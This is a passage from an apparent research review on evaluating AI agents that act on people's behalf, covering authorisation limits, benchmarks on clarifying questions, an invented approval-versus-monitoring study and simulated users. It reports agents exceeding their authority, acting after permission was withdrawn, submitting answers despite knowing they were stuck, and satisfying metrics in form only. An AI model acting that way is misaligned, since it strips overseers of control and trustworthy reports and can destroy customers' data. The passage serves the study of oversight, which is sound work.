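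Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a constraint by removing unauthorised actions from the list of options before comparing utilities. If lack of permission only carried a penalty, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. With a penalty of 10, for example, a benefit of 11 would justify an unauthorised deletion. They also remove any action whose chance of causing severe loss exceeds a set limit, even if someone has permitted it.

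Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the developer wants the deletion, and a wrongful deletion has a utility of −4. Deleting has an expected utility of 0.95 and asking 0.90, so the utility rule favours deleting. But if the developer has said "don't delete anything without my approval", the agent has to ask or wait, because the 99% is only a prediction that the developer would consent. Tang and colleagues therefore keep a record of permissions that only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter.

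A strict constraint could stop an agent from preventing harm. If the agent notices at night that a faulty script is deleting customer records, it may have no authority to stop the script and nobody to ask. The shop can prepare for foreseeable emergencies by granting limited authority in advance, such as permission to pause any job that is deleting records. It can't foresee every emergency, so the constraint will occasionally keep the agent from preventing harm. That seems acceptable, because the safety of an agent that may override its limits whenever it expects enough benefit depends on its estimates, which are often badly calibrated.

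A harder problem is that permission can be as vague as the request. "Clear out", for example, may or may not authorise deletion, and the constraint doesn't settle which. Tang and colleagues suggest separate tiers of permission for reading, drafting, reversible changes, outside communication and irreversible commitments. The agent could then interpret the request freely when drafting a list, but would need an unambiguous instruction before deleting anything.

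Permission also has to be valid when the action happens. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. For example, at ten o'clock the developer might approve archiving 1,500 accounts, at noon finance might withdraw that approval, and at one the agent might still run the command. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is for the service that makes the change to check the permission at that moment.

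He also tested five models that had been told the authorisation rule. When they received timely notice of a change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, while the other two did so less reliably. Without notice, all five mostly finished the task with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by checking whether their permission was still valid.

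*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measured such overstepping on 286 tasks based on real incidents. It tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce overstepping. The rate was similar whether or not overstepping caused direct harm, so a test that checks only for harm would miss many cases. Ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Asking the person in charge before finishing could help agents stay within their authority.

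### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Several benchmarks take well-specified coding problems and remove information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and compared agents that had the full issue, an incomplete one, or an incomplete one plus a simulated user who could answer questions. Models struggled to tell complete issues from incomplete ones, but interacting with the user on incomplete issues improved performance by up to 74% compared with not interacting. The main difficulty was therefore noticing the need to ask.

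*Ask or Assume?* (2026) used another incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified to test a group of agents designed to detect missing information and ask for it. The group solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The two set-ups differ in more than their questions, so the eight-point gap can't be attributed to asking alone. The group asked more questions on complex issues than on simple ones, and Anthropic likewise found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often on complex tasks.

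*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they need. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries from other collections and put three to five gaps in each. The gaps were missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictions. One query, for example, was about "quick pit stops" but gave no time limit. Agents could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps. The researchers avoided SWE-bench Verified because models have memorised many of its problems, so an agent could fill a gap from memory instead of asking.

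The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option to ask. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap.

| Model | Full information | Could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
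| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in completed tasks overstates how poorly the agents asked for missing information, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If the gaps were independent, an agent that found each one with a probability of 0.61 would find all four in a task only 14% of the time. Recall is the fairer measure, but it was still low, with every model missing more than 60% of the gaps on software tasks.

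The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may be out of date.

Trinh and colleagues also show why an agent can't always ask everything at the start. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had looked at the data. Similarly, the shop's agent might discover only after running both queries that the two definitions of "inactive" select different accounts. An early question is easier for the developer, but the agent may have to read first to know what to ask.

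Training can improve the timing of questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 for each question about a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Precision and recall both improved, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks. Without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The designers therefore set a threshold like Horvitz's through their choice of rewards.

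Ji and colleagues, who gave agents vague instructions for operational tasks, also recorded what the agents did when they didn't act. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of all runs in one agent program and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. The rate also varied with the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

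Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, as Horvitz's rule would predict, but only slightly more often when the stakes were higher. Haiku's rate of asking in Claude Code rose only from 42.0% to 47.1% when a mistake could affect a shared or production system. Under the rule, greater possible harm should raise the threshold for acting and lead to more questions, unless the agent was already asking whenever it had any doubt. These agents probably weren't doing that, because they acted on the wrong target too often.

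Some tests, such as *ClarEval* (2026), tell agents to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. *ClarEval* adds three kinds of ambiguity to coding problems. Such a test can show whether an agent asks good questions, but not whether it would ask them without being told to.

### Needless and missing questions

An evaluator can't tell a careful agent from an annoying one just by counting questions. A question is needless, and lowers precision, if its answer couldn't change what the agent should do or if the agent could have found the answer by looking. A question is missing, and lowers recall, if the agent guessed at something only the developer could have told it.

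Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything, because the score depends on precision as well as recall. For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%.

A combined score can still hide which fault an agent has. Suppose the clean-up request leaves four things unspecified: what "inactive" means, whether to archive or delete, what to do about unpaid invoices, and whether to warn customers first.

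| Agent (illustration) | Questions | About a gap | Gaps filled | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Pestering | 16 | 4 | 4 | 25% | 100% | 40% |

The hasty and pestering agents have the same score, but the hasty agent's fault can do much more harm. At a penalty of 0.1 per interruption, the pestering agent's 12 needless questions add up to 1.2. If the hasty agent asks only about invoices and then wrongly deletes the accounts, the result is 4.8 worse than waiting. The evaluator should therefore report precision and recall separately and weight each question the agent failed to ask by the harm a wrong guess could do. Needless questions can also add to approval fatigue.

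HiL-Bench can't show how often an agent asks when nothing is missing, because every task it scores has at least three gaps. The earlier comparison of clear and ambiguous requests addresses this, because any question about the ambiguity is needless in the clear version. HiL-Bench's simulated person also never gets tired or answers carelessly. To include such behavior, the evaluator can use real developers and record whether their answers were right.

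The evaluator also needs a category for agents that state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap in the request. Stating an assumption is often the best choice for a report, since the reader can ask for another version, and it is also reasonable for a draft list of accounts. But if the agent writes "I assumed you meant purchases" after deleting 2,400 accounts, the evaluator should record that it failed to ask a question it needed to ask.

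## An evaluation of delegation worked through

One study can combine the measures from supervisory control, common ground and mixed initiative. The invented study below tests whether a developer should approve every action an agent takes, or agree on a plan with the agent and then monitor the work.

### The question and the unit

The study's unit of analysis is one delegation, which runs from when the developer starts writing the request until they accept the result or give up. It includes every question, correction, approval and repair.

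Zhu and Cai argue that any result for an agent is a result for a whole system, made up of the model, the software around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates. If more experienced developers happened to work in one arrangement, or the agent software changed halfway through, the evaluator could no longer attribute a difference in results to the arrangement. Zhu and Cai also separate the people who delegate from the people affected by the consequences. The shop's customers, for example, could lose their accounts without having taken part in the exchange.

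Acceptance ends the unit but doesn't show that the job succeeded, because a developer can accept a wrong result. The evaluator compares the database with an answer key and classifies each delegation as correct, an irreversible error, or another failure. The last group covers wrong results that someone can still undo and jobs the developer abandoned.

### Tasks, baselines and planted faults

Twenty developers work on copies of the shop's database. The 100 tasks are similar to the account clean-up and include merging duplicate customers and removing expired discount codes. For each task, the developer gets a brief that explains the purpose ("we pay for every live account, but keep anyone who still visits the site") and writes the request in their own words. If the researchers wrote the requests, the study couldn't show how well developers delegate.

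Every task appears once in each of four arrangements, with a different developer each time so that nobody knows the traps in advance:

- **Developer alone:** the developer does the job with their usual tools and no agent.
- **Agent alone:** the agent receives a developer's request and nobody answers its questions.
- **Approve every action:** the agent waits for permission before each step.
- **Plan, then monitor:** the two agree a plan, and the developer watches and steps in when needed.

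Forty of the tasks contain a planted difficulty. In some, the obvious wording has two meanings that select different records. In others, archiving fails partway through, or the finance team sends the developer a new requirement after the work has started. The other 60 contain no planted difficulty, so needless questions and interruptions show up there.

To test monitoring, the researchers also need actions with known faults. Software can swap the agent's query for one with the wrong criterion before the developer sees it. These swaps belong in a separate set of runs. A developer working alone never faces them, so including them in the main comparison would make the agent look worse than it is.

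The log records every message and command, what each approval request displayed, each change of permission, the time the developer spent, and the state of the database before and after every change. It also includes the agent's final report, but only as something the developer read, not as evidence of what happened.

### One measure for each idea

| Concept | Measure | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
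| Supervisory control | Share of mistakes the developer corrects before they take effect | The correction comes after the accounts have gone |
| Level of automation | Share of actions the agent takes with less approval than the developer required | The agent archives first and reports afterwards |
| Situation awareness | Share of correct answers when the session pauses just before a change | The developer knows the count but not the criterion |
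| Reliance | Sensitivity (d'), from the shares of faulty and sound actions the developer stops | The developer can't tell a bad query from a good one |
| Neglect time | Longest run in which at least 90% of jobs stay free of serious mistakes | The developer comes back too late |
| Common ground | Overlap between the accounts that each party's separately stated definition selects | Both write "inactive" and mean different things |
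| Joint activity | Share of forced changes of plan that the agent announces before acting | The agent quietly switches from archiving to deleting |
| Initiative | Share of decisions led by the party with the necessary information | The agent chooses the definition of "inactive" |
| Threshold for asking | Share of gaps in the request that the agent asks about, reported with the share of its questions that concern a gap | The agent guesses, or pesters the developer |

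Fan-out is missing because each developer runs only one agent at a time.

The measures are most useful together. Suppose developers approve most of the faulty queries. If they also give wrong answers when the session pauses, they probably don't understand what the agent is doing, and a better display might help. If they answer correctly, a better display won't help much, and the evaluator should look at deadlines or at how many prompts the developers had already seen.

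Because the pauses can influence what developers do, the evaluator should pause only some sessions, chosen at random.

### An invented comparison

Suppose the study gives these results for 100 tasks in each arrangement. A correct result is worth 30 minutes of a developer's time, and the minutes include any time spent on repairs.

| Arrangement (illustration) | Correct | Irreversible errors | Other failures | Human minutes per task | Net value in minutes, before irreversible errors |
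|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 88 | 1 | 11 | 24 | 240 |
| Agent alone | 70 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 1,900 |
| Approve every action | 84 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 1,120 |
| Plan, then monitor | 90 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2,100 |

The last column is 84 × 30 − 100 × 14 = 1,120 minutes for approving every action. It is 90 × 30 − 100 × 6 = 2,100 minutes for planning and monitoring, a gain of 980 minutes. The time saved accounts for 800 of those minutes, and the six extra correct results account for the other 180.

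But planning and monitoring also leads to two more irreversible errors. It is the better arrangement only if each one costs less than

980/2 = 490 minutes

or a little over eight hours. Losing an old sales report that someone can rebuild in an afternoon would cost less than that. Losing 1,300 active customers would cost far more.

Including the baselines changes the advice. If avoiding an irreversible error is worth between 490 and 880 minutes, approving every action is best. Above 880 minutes, the developer should do the job alone, because avoiding one more error is then worth more than the time the agent saves. Letting the agent work alone is never best at these figures, though someone who looked only at human time would choose it.

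The shop could also combine the arrangements, with the developer monitoring reversible work and approving only deletions. The evaluator would have to test this combination separately instead of estimating its results from the table, because people may read a rare approval request more carefully than one of fifty.

### What 100 tasks can show

A difference of two errors is much too small to justify choosing one arrangement over the other. If both were equally risky, six errors would still split four to two or more unevenly about 69% of the time, just as six coin tosses usually don't give three heads and three tails.

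A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about four fewer errors per 100 tasks to about eight more. If planning and monitoring really caused eight more, it would be worth choosing only if an error were less bad than losing about two hours, but if it caused fewer, it would be better however bad an error was. The evaluator would need about 1,140 tasks in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates of 2% and 4%.

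The difference between 84 and 90 correct results is also uncertain, with an interval from about three fewer to fifteen more. Human time is easier to measure because every task gives a figure in minutes, not just a record of whether a rare event occurred.

If an evaluator found no irreversible errors in 100 tasks, they could rule out only error rates above roughly 3%, because an arrangement with a true rate of 3% would complete 100 tasks without such an error about 5% of the time. A shop that ran 1,000 such jobs a year could still face 30 irreversible errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without an irreversible error.

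Even these figures hold only if the task results are independent. They may not be, because each developer does five tasks in each arrangement, and a careless developer may be careless in all five. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between developers, 100 tasks provide only about as much information as 71 independent ones.

An evaluator who can't run thousands of tasks can study the steps that lead to an error. For example, if the agent proposes a wrongful deletion in 10% of tasks and developers allow 20% of those proposals, about 2% of tasks end in a wrongful deletion. Both shares are easier to estimate than the final rate, especially if the evaluator plants faults.

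### People, AI and both together

A comparison like this needs results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, but few researchers report all three. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three, and found 106, with 370 results in total.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" distinguishes augmentation, in which the combination beats the person alone, from synergy, in which it beats both the person and the AI working alone. It measures both with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, combinations beat people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

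Results varied widely around the average. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Similarly, in the clean-up, a developer who doesn't know the billing system may reject a correct query and approve a wrong one.

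Combinations did worse on decisions (g = −0.27) than on creating content (g = 0.19), although the gain for content was not clearly different from zero. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

These results have little bearing on agents that act while the person is elsewhere, for example by changing a database. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

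The newer evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that covers more recent studies of generative AI, again found augmentation but negative synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the experiments used a single measure of accuracy, and recommend also reporting time, cost and the consequences of different errors. In the invented comparison, approving every action gives 84 correct results against the developer's 88, so by accuracy alone it achieves neither synergy nor augmentation. But it saves ten minutes a task, which makes it the better choice unless irreversible errors are very expensive.

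### Working in a shared space

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a test in which a person and an agent share a workspace and either can act or write at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing a table of data. In one version, a language model played the user and held back information that the agent had to ask for. In the other, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o in 150 sessions.

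In the sessions with people, users preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data and 66% for related work. With 50 comparisons per task, the figure for related work could be as low as 53%. People may also favour a result they helped to produce. The agent working alone had only the opening request, so much of the advantage may have come from what users told the other agent later.

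In the simulated sessions, whether collaboration outperforms the agent alone can depend on how undelivered work is scored. Shao and colleagues scored quality only for jobs that the pair delivered within 30 steps. For travel, GPT-4o alone delivered 87.3% of plans with an average score of 0.591, while the best collaborative version delivered 73.5% with an average of 0.667. If undelivered plans score zero, the agent alone averages 0.52 and the collaborative version 0.49. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favours collaboration, by 0.64 to 0.57.

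Shao and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly the parties shared the initiative. Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if one party never leads. This measure would mislead an evaluator comparing the two 40-move sessions in the earlier illustration, because the worse session, where each party led 20 times, would score 1 and the better one would score 0.29.

The researchers' reading of the logs is more informative. They found communication failures, such as not reporting progress or giving a poor summary, in 65% of the sessions with people, and failures to follow the state of the work in 40%. The main results don't include people working alone or the time people spent, so they can't show whether collaborating was worth it. The agents tested are also about two years old.

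### When the user also has to act

In most agent benchmarks, the user can only talk to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the user tools as well. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent can change the customer's account, but only the simulated customer can switch off airplane mode or restart the phone. The shop's setup would be similar if the agent could not access the live database and had to tell the developer which commands to run.

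The design's most useful comparison separates solving the problem from guiding someone through it. In one condition, the agent controlled everything, including the phone. When it had to work through the customer, success fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The agent with full control also received a written summary of the problem, so some of the drop may come from having to diagnose the problem. In another condition, the agent received the correct sequence of steps and only had to get them carried out.

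The account study could borrow both conditions. If an agent fails with the developer's request but succeeds with the full brief, it can do the work but didn't learn what the developer wanted. If it fails even with the brief, the problem is something other than not knowing what the developer wanted.

Barres and colleagues also checked their simulated customer. It made mistakes in 8 of 50 conversations, and in 3 of them the mistake prevented the agent from succeeding. That is too few to explain an 18-point drop alone, although the sample is small. More importantly, the test leaves out supervision. The customer follows instructions and reports what the phone shows, but doesn't check the agent's plan, catch its mistakes or have anything else to do. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores don't describe current agents.

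### Cues for choosing an agent

In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) studies the earlier decision of whom to delegate to. Gu used Chatbot Arena comparisons, in which people choose between two models' answers to a prompt. Gu sorted the prompts into 30 types and calculated how often each model won within each type, using the share of ties as a warning that a type is risky.

Gu then proposes that the system show the user how it has classified the task, let them correct the classification, and pick the model with the best record for that type of task. If ties are common, the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the work. It also explains its choice of model to the user and logs the decision.

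The evidence for the cues is thin. Knowing the task type raised the accuracy of predicting which model would win from 54.1% to 54.8%, or seven more correct predictions in every 1,000. It reduced the mean squared error in predicting difficulty from 2.567 to 2.463, so the typical error on a ten-point scale fell from about 1.60 to 1.57. Gu used single chat replies and reported no test of whether the procedure helps people delegate better.

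A tie is also an unreliable sign of risk, because two answers can tie by being equally good. And because the warning applies to a type of task rather than a particular request, the system might class "Clear out the inactive customer accounts" with routine database jobs that have few ties, then go ahead without asking what "inactive" means. The editable task type and the log could still be useful, and an evaluator could test them as an extra arrangement.

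### Simulated users who are too helpful

Replacing the 20 developers with a language model would make thousands of tasks affordable, but the results might not apply to real developers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

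The simulated users made the job easier. They gave more details at the start, while a real customer might offer only a first name and a vague complaint. They were also more polite and wrote longer messages. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, the simulated users tended to suggest another approach instead of complaining.

Telling a simulated user to be less helpful is not enough to make it realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, some habits became more like people's, but the overall match got worse.

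*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users can understate an agent's success rate with real people as well as overstate it. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this discrepancy is chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and there were only three tasks at each level. Still, the results are a reason not to correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

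Seshadri and colleagues also changed only the model that played the user, and the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That gap is wider than the one between 84 and 90 correct results in the invented comparison. Among real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that one standard simulated user would hide.

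Checking that a simulated user follows its script doesn't solve this. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on how well they follow their instructions, and states that this is not a measure of realism. One of the customers in τ²-Bench is told to be patient, listen attentively and give detailed feedback on every step. A model could play that part perfectly and still be a poor stand-in for a developer who is busy with another job. Some researchers also train agents with simulated users, so an agent could learn to rely on patience that real developers don't have.

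Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. For the account study, simulated developers could help find faults in the tasks and discard hopeless agents. Comparing approval with monitoring still requires real developers, because the comparison depends on how people's attention lapses.

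Real users may disagree with the answer key. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those that passed, they judged a third to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers see this as a weakness of the automatic check, but some people may also have accepted a wrong result, like a developer who reads "2,400 inactive accounts cleared" and moves on. The evaluator should record both judgements and examine the cases where they differ.

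### Good behaviour in form only

An agent can score well on several of the measures without coordinating any better. For example, if it earns credit for each question about a gap, it can ask what "inactive" means and then run the query it had already written, regardless of the answer.

Self-reports are the easiest measures to satisfy superficially. For example, in the standard version of the trading task that Chen and colleagues used, Llama 4 agents reported a confidence of 0.88 in their shared understanding but completed no trades.

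Tying each measure to an effect makes it harder to satisfy this way. For example, a question should count only if the agent's next query reflects the answer. The evaluator can also change the planted difficulties between rounds and keep some secret, since developers may train an agent on any test they can see.

### Skills that fade after the study

In Seshadri and colleagues' study, people needed 35 to 40 minutes for all their tasks, and the sessions with coding agents described earlier were about as short. Researchers can measure misunderstandings in that time, but it is far too short for people to lose a skill such as writing database queries.

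Bainbridge's argument about plant operators suggests that this could bias the comparison in favour of planning and monitoring. Developers who take part have usually spent years writing queries by hand, which helps them catch mistakes when they start monitoring. If that skill fades, they may catch fewer a year later. Suppose irreversible errors under monitoring rise from four to six per 100 tasks while everything else stays the same. Monitoring then produces four more of these errors per 100 tasks than approval, instead of two, and the two arrangements come out equal when each error is counted as 245 minutes rather than 490.

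Monitoring could also improve over time, because developers learn what an agent gets wrong and write better instructions. Approval may get worse as people tire of the prompts. A short study can't show which of these effects is largest.

To find out, the evaluator could test the same developers at the start and again after six months or a year. At each test, they would do one clean-up by hand and repair another that an agent had left half finished. A similar group that kept writing its own queries would show how much of any change came from using the agent. Developers who leave or stop using the agent should stay in the analysis where possible, since the agent may have worked worst for them.

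### What one score hides

It would be convenient to report a single number for each arrangement, but that number depends heavily on the price of an irreversible error:

| Arrangement (illustration) | Net value at 100 minutes per error | At 490 minutes | At 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 140 | −250 | −760 |
| Approve every action | 920 | 140 | −880 |
| Plan, then monitor | 1,700 | 140 | −1,900 |

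At 490 minutes, the two ways of working with the agent have the same score, although one takes more than twice as much of the developer's time and the other makes twice as many irreversible errors. A software team should not treat them as equal, because the harm from those errors depends partly on how good its backups are.

Averaging scores for behaviour has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of how closely a simulated user resembles people into an index out of 100. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same index, 73.5 and 73.7, but they score 88.1 and 66.6 on reactions to errors. An evaluator testing how an agent copes with an annoyed developer would have good reason to simulate the developer with GPT-5.1, even though its index is slightly lower.

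Converting everything into minutes also hides that the developer gains the 980 minutes while the customers lose their accounts. Adding the two together assumes that enough time saved for one person makes up for a loss to another who never agreed to the exchange. To avoid that assumption, the evaluator can report correct results, human time and irreversible errors separately, state who bears each loss, and give how many minutes an error must count for before the preferred arrangement changes. The shop can then decide how many irreversible errors it is willing to risk before it looks at how much time it would save.
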